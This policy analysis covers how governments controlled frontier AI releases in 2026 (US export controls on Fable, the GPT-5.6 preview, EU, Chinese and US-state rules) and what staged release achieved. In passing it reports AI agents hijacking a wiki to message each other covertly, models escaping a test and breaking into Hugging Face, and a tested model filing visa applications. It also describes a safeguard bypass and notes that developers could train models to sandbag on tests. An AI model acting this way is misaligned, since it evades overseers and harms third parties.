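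The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials early access, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Early access could therefore be useful even if officials never objected to a release.

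Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have early access, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days. The developer could legally release the model, but the Brennan Center notes that doing so would risk legal and financial retaliation. The reviewers may also lack staff, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for designing the test, had lost a third of its workforce.

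Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's text is narrower. One clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, and another preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers ten days later without violating the order.

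Trump could not have created a general licensing system by executive order, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose such a duty on private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because he had neither. A Just Security article predicts that courts would quickly block an AI permit system with no plausible basis in a statute, and the June order cites no statute.

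### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with different safeguards, like the later 5.2 versions, and Mythos went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

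The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If so, the public had access to a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and officials had a strong case for acting quickly.

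Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The government had provided only verbal evidence, and its letter did not explain the security concern. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

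Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

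In the calculation for Heron, h is only the harm that a release adds. If attackers could get the same help from models already on sale, h was close to zero and withdrawing Fable protected almost nobody. If the technique unlocked everything Mythos could do, h may have been very large. Anthropic's results support the first possibility, but they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, and they come from a company that wanted its product back on sale. A better test would have used the same technique on much harder targets and compared Fable with both Mythos and an older model. Officials could have published the scores without revealing how the technique worked.

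On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

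Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal, unless other agencies had evidence that CAISI lacked.

Fable's return depended on more than fixing the flaw. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions also relied on Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and significant computing power. These promises may improve safety, but a company that is losing revenue every day can't easily refuse such requests, and no published rule limits what officials can ask for.

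### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

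Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban cut off foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law seems a better fit, but it covers only exports.

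A model's weights are the easiest part to control, because sending them to a foreign company would transfer the technology itself. But someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, without ever receiving the weights. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

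The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled code, the version a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled code.

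Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer from Fable might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a regulated hacking tool. This could justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weak basis for banning all foreign use, since most answers have nothing to do with hacking. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory plausible on its face, while *Harvard Law Review* called it "novel and uncertain". The government's power seems fairly strong over weights and much weaker over ordinary use of a hosted model.

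The remedy under export law also did not match the danger, because American criminals could have used the technique just as well as foreign ones. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals would have kept access, while foreign researchers at Anthropic could not have used the model to help repair its safeguards.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence or appealed within the Commerce Department. Going to court was harder, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. Companies can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government, arguing among other things that remote use of a model is not an export. The department lifted the controls a week later, which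 probably gave the court less reason to decide whether remote use is an export.

### Could a release ban violate free speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

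The court has allowed some licensing of speech, but only with strict procedures. In a 1965 case about film censorship, it said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the film is unprotected. The June letter met none of these requirements. If they applied to AI, officials could not hold back a model and wait for its developer to sue.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program's source code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

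Bernstein wanted to publish code that other mathematicians could read. Someone publishing a model's weights could make a similar argument, although few people can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Anthropic was selling a service, and a court might see a ban on a service that can break into computers as restricting conduct rather than speech. But people also use Fable to write and find information, so a complete ban blocks a lot of speech to prevent a few dangerous acts. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes.

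A rule based only on measured hacking ability would be much easier to defend than one that considered the opinions in a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make release conditional on changes to a model's output, and cites Trump's earlier order against "woke AI". The James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, compares such a power to the Chinese government's control over AI products' output. No public evidence shows that officials made such a demand of Anthropic or OpenAI.

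### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, the day the government let some organisations use Mythos again. Instead, it offered its three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

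Most of the public evidence about the danger came from OpenAI. Its strongest model, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It had not produced a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, which was one of its reasons for releasing the model in phases.

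The reason for also restricting Terra is less clear. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Attackers could already use GPT-5.5, so holding back Terra may have prevented little additional harm. Terra may still have posed some risk, because OpenAI also found that all three models got better at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason. Officials did not publicly explain why all three models needed the same treatment.

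No formal order required the preview, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal. The company called the preview a short-term step and objected that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Nobody published test results explaining what had changed in those twelve days.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the restriction on OpenAI settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic. It did show that officials were willing to restrict more than one company, but they sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic a legal order after its own. This difference may have an innocent explanation. According to Sacks, Anthropic had already released Fable and refused a request to withdraw it.

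### The secret framework and the Super Intelligence Force

According to the Center for American Progress, in early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish the framework. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to perform badly on a published test and so avoid the controls. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the deadlines, who makes each decision, the rules for choosing partners and how to challenge a decision.

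On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards.

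The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this instruction to an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for advising on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the president's science advisers to study the risks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

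The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

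The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies adopt the standards to be checked. The companies have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. None of these commitments requires a company to delay a release until an auditor is satisfied. The commitments could still matter if auditors report serious problems to the government, because officials have already shown that they can restrict a model without a new law.

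The main decisions differed in how much the public could learn about them and whether anyone could challenge them.

| Decision | Risk cited | Public evidence | Who had access | Who did not | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Hacking with advanced models | No test results, since the test is classified | No change | No change | Nobody gained a right to appeal |
| Export controls of 12 June | A way around Fable's safeguards | A letter without technical details, and Anthropic's own account | No customers | All customers, including Americans | Anthropic, within the Commerce Department; court challenges were difficult |
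| Partial return of Mythos on 26 June | Same | Anthropic's account, and reports of a letter citing progress in the talks | Selected US organisations | Foreign partners, and everyone who had used Fable | Same |
| GPT-5.6 preview of 26 June | Hacking before intelligence agencies could study the models | OpenAI's own tests | Selected partners | The general public | Nobody, because there was no formal order |
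| August framework | Hacking, under the June order | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deadlines of 3 December | Unsafe models | A list of commitments | No change | No change | No appeal needed, because the commitments are voluntary |

### Is this licensing?

For 18 days in June, the law required Anthropic to have a licence, but only for foreigners' access. GPT-5.6 is a better example of de facto licensing, because OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. It is harder to say whether the system still works this way, because the framework is secret.

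When Trump signed the June order, Dean W. Ball, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that it would lead to involuntary licensing. By 26 June Ball considered the prediction correct, and complained that no developer knew how to get a licence. Since then, Anthropic has regained its market after blocking one technique and promising to cooperate, and OpenAI has got approval after a twelve-day preview. A third developer with a similar model could not learn from these two cases what test score to aim for, how long to wait or what else officials might want.

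The best argument for the administration is that it had to act before Congress did. A developer can switch a hosted model back on within hours, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. If officials believed the technique unlocked Mythos, it was reasonable to suspend Fable while they checked. Sacks argues that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". This argument supports a short suspension followed by evidence, but it does not explain why officials published no technical findings after Anthropic blocked the technique.

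The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting any president make such decisions alone and in secret. A president could, for example, hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival company in which the president's family had invested.

The administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic makes this concern more serious. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with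 Anthropic. Allies of the administration deny that the conflict influenced the June decision. Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, so the public evidence does not show that they were retaliating.

Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, that the present arrangement might be worse than FDA-style approval for AI, which the institute opposes. An agency created by Congress has to give reasons, let outsiders criticise them and allow appeals. The FDA's voucher programme shows that such an agency can still make secretive decisions, but a company whose drug the FDA rejects at least knows which legal standard it failed to meet and where to appeal.

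Companies may also benefit from the secrecy. Just Security argues that large developers could prefer informal deals if they trust their access to the White House, since smaller rivals would struggle to get the same attention. It cites a law firm that advises companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The leading labs did not necessarily want the June controls, which deprived Anthropic of its newest products and delayed OpenAI's.

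Many critics want the government to keep some power to block a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues for this, though it calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Even as it withdrew Fable, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with assessments by outside experts and protection against political favouritism. Several bills before Congress would create a formal power to block releases.

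NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the classified test as a useful foundation for a mandatory system, because it would give the government its own measure of when a model becomes dangerous. Such a measure would help officials decide which models to review. But the test would not have settled the dispute over Fable, since both sides already agreed the underlying model was very good at hacking. They disagreed about how much of that ability the technique had unlocked.

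Anthropic is drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures by Anthropic's account and high on both by the administration's. An independent tester could check those scores within days and give officials a better basis for deciding. The companies drafting the scale also sell or host the models it would be used to assess, so the government would need its own testers to apply it.

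## What must developers do before release in Europe, China and US states?

Anthropic and OpenAI had almost no published rules to consult when the US federal government restricted their models in 2026. Europe, China, California and New York have published rules. Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of about €20 billion plans to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days and sell it in all four places. Only China would require official approval first, and only if someone offered Heron to the Chinese public as a service.

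### Notice without permission in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. California's threshold is ten times as high. If training runs at a steady pace, Heron passes the European threshold after three days and the Californian one after thirty. The Act covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

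The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer planning a run of this size knows from the start that it will pass the threshold, so the Commission should hear about Heron months before any customer does. The developer can argue that Heron is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months and present new reasons when it asks for a reassessment. None of these steps involves permission to train or sell the model.

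artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the developer's main duties, which are to test Heron, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta refused to sign. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

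The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a framework in which Heron's developer sets out how it will measure risks and how much risk it will accept. The developer must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. If it finds that the risk exceeds its own limit, it should not go ahead. It must repeat the process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This is a sensible way to handle a product that keeps changing, because the developer must reassess the risks but doesn't have to wait for approval.

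The developer then sends a Model Report, covering the risks and what it has done about them, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law firm BCLP says the report is due before the model goes on the market, but the Code allows the full report to be up to 15 working days late if the developer sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In either case, the developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch, so Heron's developer can release the model the same day it files the report.

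This system's weakness is that developers write so many of the definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. One company might call a model's hacking ability unacceptable only if it can complete an attack alone, while another might draw the line at useful help to a human attacker. Both could report that the same model had passed. Martino Lena wants a public classification of such choices, which would let officials compare companies without dictating the answers. That would be useful, but the AI Office would still have to decide which company was right.

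### What Brussels can do after launch

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, the maximum is €600 million.

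The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases in which they fail. If a developer promises to fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission must conduct formal proceedings, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine, whereas OpenAI had no comparable protection when it limited GPT-5.6.

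The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, took effect in July 2026 but did not postpone these powers. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also made the AI Office the main supervisor of services that a developer builds on its own model. If Heron's developer sells a Heron chatbot, AI Office officials can therefore enter its European offices, copy records and question staff about the chatbot.

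The omnibus includes one true approval rule. If a high-risk system needs an outside assessment before sale, and the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, the AI Office becomes responsible for the assessment. Private bodies will do the work on its behalf, and the developer will pay. The rule covers only a few uses, such as some biometric systems, and doesn't give the AI Office a veto over Heron itself.

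### The first months of European enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

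Two incidents at OpenAI have shown where the rules are unclear. In the first, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this in September and filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. The Code has no obvious deadline for unintended model behaviour that causes no proven damage. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a rule that relies on developers to report incidents would have failed here until someone else noticed.

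In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. The break-in therefore fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Europe gets early notice of a powerful model but may have little control over what happens during testing.

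In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which affected the EU and what they had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office may struggle to do that quickly, since its safety unit has only about 40 people. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the labs, but that would need even more staff. The Commission has not yet tested whether it can force a large American developer to change a model.

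### Registering a chatbot in China

China's rules for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials treat almost any public chatbot as such a service. The filing works as an approval, because the provider cannot properly launch until the CAC accepts it.

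A Chinese partner that wanted to offer a chatbot built on Heron would first have to test the chatbot or pay someone else to test it. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. It is the basis for a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025.

| What the partner tests | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
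| General answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The partner sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there run their own tests and pass the application to the national office.

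Part of China's test is political. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard's first group of risks includes content that incites the overthrow of the state or damages the country's image, alongside terrorism and pornography. The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system and history, so it cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics and has to give answers that officials will accept.

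Heron could pass all of this even if it could break into a hospital's computers, because the question banks measure the content of a chatbot's answers, not its skill at hacking. China has newer guidance on misuse and loss of control, including a safety framework from September 2025, but that framework is voluntary.

The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and passed its second after asking other companies for advice, in a process that took months. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, but applicants can't easily predict when they will pass. Foreign policy may also affect the wait. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up AI features that Apple and Alibaba had developed for Chinese iPhones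 because of trade tensions with the United States.

China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public there, so a Chinese lab can generally post a model's weights for anyone to download without first passing the chatbot tests. If the lab also runs its own chatbot, as most do, it needs to file that service. A company that builds a public service on the downloaded weights also has to deal with the CAC.

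This arrangement makes sense if the main aim is to control what people in China read. It is a poor way to prevent misuse, because it puts the strictest check on a hosted service, which officials can shut down, and a much lighter one on releasing model weights, which nobody can undo. Others can also remove political restrictions from released weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

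Chinese regulators have been more willing than European regulators to remove products. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and websites, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. Most were small services, many of them unregistered or used to make fake images. The figure shows that the CAC can enforce rules across a large market, but it is weak evidence of whether the agency would block an important model from a leading Chinese lab on safety grounds.

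### Enforceable promises in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Heron's developer must publish its safety plan, a summary of its risk assessments, the model's intended uses, and how far outside evaluators took part in the assessments, all by launch day. Officials don't have to read any of this before the launch, and the statute gives nobody the power to delay or stop the launch.

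The developer must keep the promises in its own plan. If the plan says that Heron will not go on sale until its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer launches when they stop 95%, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of €20 billion takes in that much about every half hour, so embarrassment probably deters it more than the fine.

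An early dispute showed how hard such promises can be to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's published framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely. The AI Office can tell a developer that its framework is inadequate, but California must largely accept the framework as written.

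New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Developers would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace much of it with rules modelled on California's. The amended Act drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

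New York is stricter than California in some ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. But neither state can stop Heron's launch, and Congress could override both laws.

### Whose interests come first?

| Place | What Heron's developer or partner must do before launch | Can officials block the launch? | Strongest response afterwards |
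|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, assess the risks and, under the Code, report to the AI Office | No | Withdrawal or recall, and a fine of up to €600 million |
| China, public service | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing | Yes | Suspension of the service |
| China, weights only | No comparable test | Not under the rules for public services | Action against services built on the weights |
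| California | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | No | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Publish much the same information as in California | No | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The two American laws work best for developers and for customers who want Heron early. People whom Heron might harm get information and faster incident reports, but depend on a competitor, journalist or legislator to act on them. European rules protect the public more, because the Commission hears about the model sooner and can remove it later. But they still allow the first harm to happen, which is easiest to defend when the model is hosted and its effects are reversible, and hardest when its weights are published.

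China's system prioritizes the state's interest in political control. Chinese users wait longer and get a chatbot that avoids or distorts some subjects. Labs that publish their model weights do better, because they can win users abroad while the CAC is still examining the service at home. Foreigners who might suffer from misuse of those weights have no say in the decision.

### Keeping a model out of one market

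A global developer that doesn't want to accept a country's strict rules can launch there late, offer a weaker version or stay out of that market.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Its dispute was mainly about whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, not about the AI Act. When Meta published the Llama 3.2 weights that September, the licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights over the multimodal models, though the text-only models remained available.

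The licence let Europeans use finished products that contained the models, so an American company could build a service on Llama and sell it in Berlin, but a Berlin company could not legally build the same service. Meta lost little direct revenue because it was giving the weights away. European developers suffered much of the harm from Meta's dispute with European regulators.

Delaying a release can also help a regulator obtain changes. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but postponed the EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Bard reached the EU in July with clearer privacy information and more control for users. The regulator had no general power to approve chatbots, but Google wanted to avoid a privacy law dispute at launch.

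A model may be unavailable in a market for reasons other than regulation. In spring 2026, European officials were frustrated that they had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it had access, if needed, once its powers began in August. But Anthropic was restricting Mythos to selected organisations everywhere, so the officials' lack of access doesn't show that the company was avoiding European law.

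For Heron's developer, the choice depends on what it would lose by launching. If European customers would pay €3 billion a year, the maximum fine equals about ten weeks of those sales, which is too little to justify staying away for long. A serious risk that the Commission would order a withdrawal is a better reason to wait, because customers who had built their work around Heron would suddenly lose it. Few developers would stay out of California to avoid a $1 million penalty.

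Withholding Heron from the EU would do little to protect a hospital in Berlin, because an attacker could use it from another country or through a false account.

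## What does a delayed or restricted release cost, and what does it buy?

Delaying Heron's release everywhere might protect a hospital in Berlin if the hospital's suppliers used the time to repair their software, but keeping the model out of Europe alone would not. Anthropic tried to allow time for such repairs in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Nine weeks later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards.

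Glasswing is the best evidence so far of what a staged release can achieve, although most of the figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic also restricted the release voluntarily, so the results can show what defenders do with a head start, but not whether a government has to impose such a restriction.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

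Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures for these are more detailed and less encouraging.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview suspected a flaw | 6,202 |
| Experts, mostly from outside firms, checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
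| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked it to.)

Maintainers had therefore fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Many still had time left, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But others were overwhelmed, and a few asked Anthropic to report more slowly. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, objects that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unrepaired flaws from attackers, but it could let an independent auditor see them.

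If repair is the bottleneck, a longer restriction helps only to the extent that maintainers can use the extra time. Wide access to a weaker model may also achieve a lot. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a security tool built on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. That number isn't comparable with the 75, because it may include minor flaws and because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. But it suggests that some of the repair work can be done without Mythos.

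A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A head start helps defenders much less if they take weeks to distribute their fixes.

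### Did Mythos need restricting?

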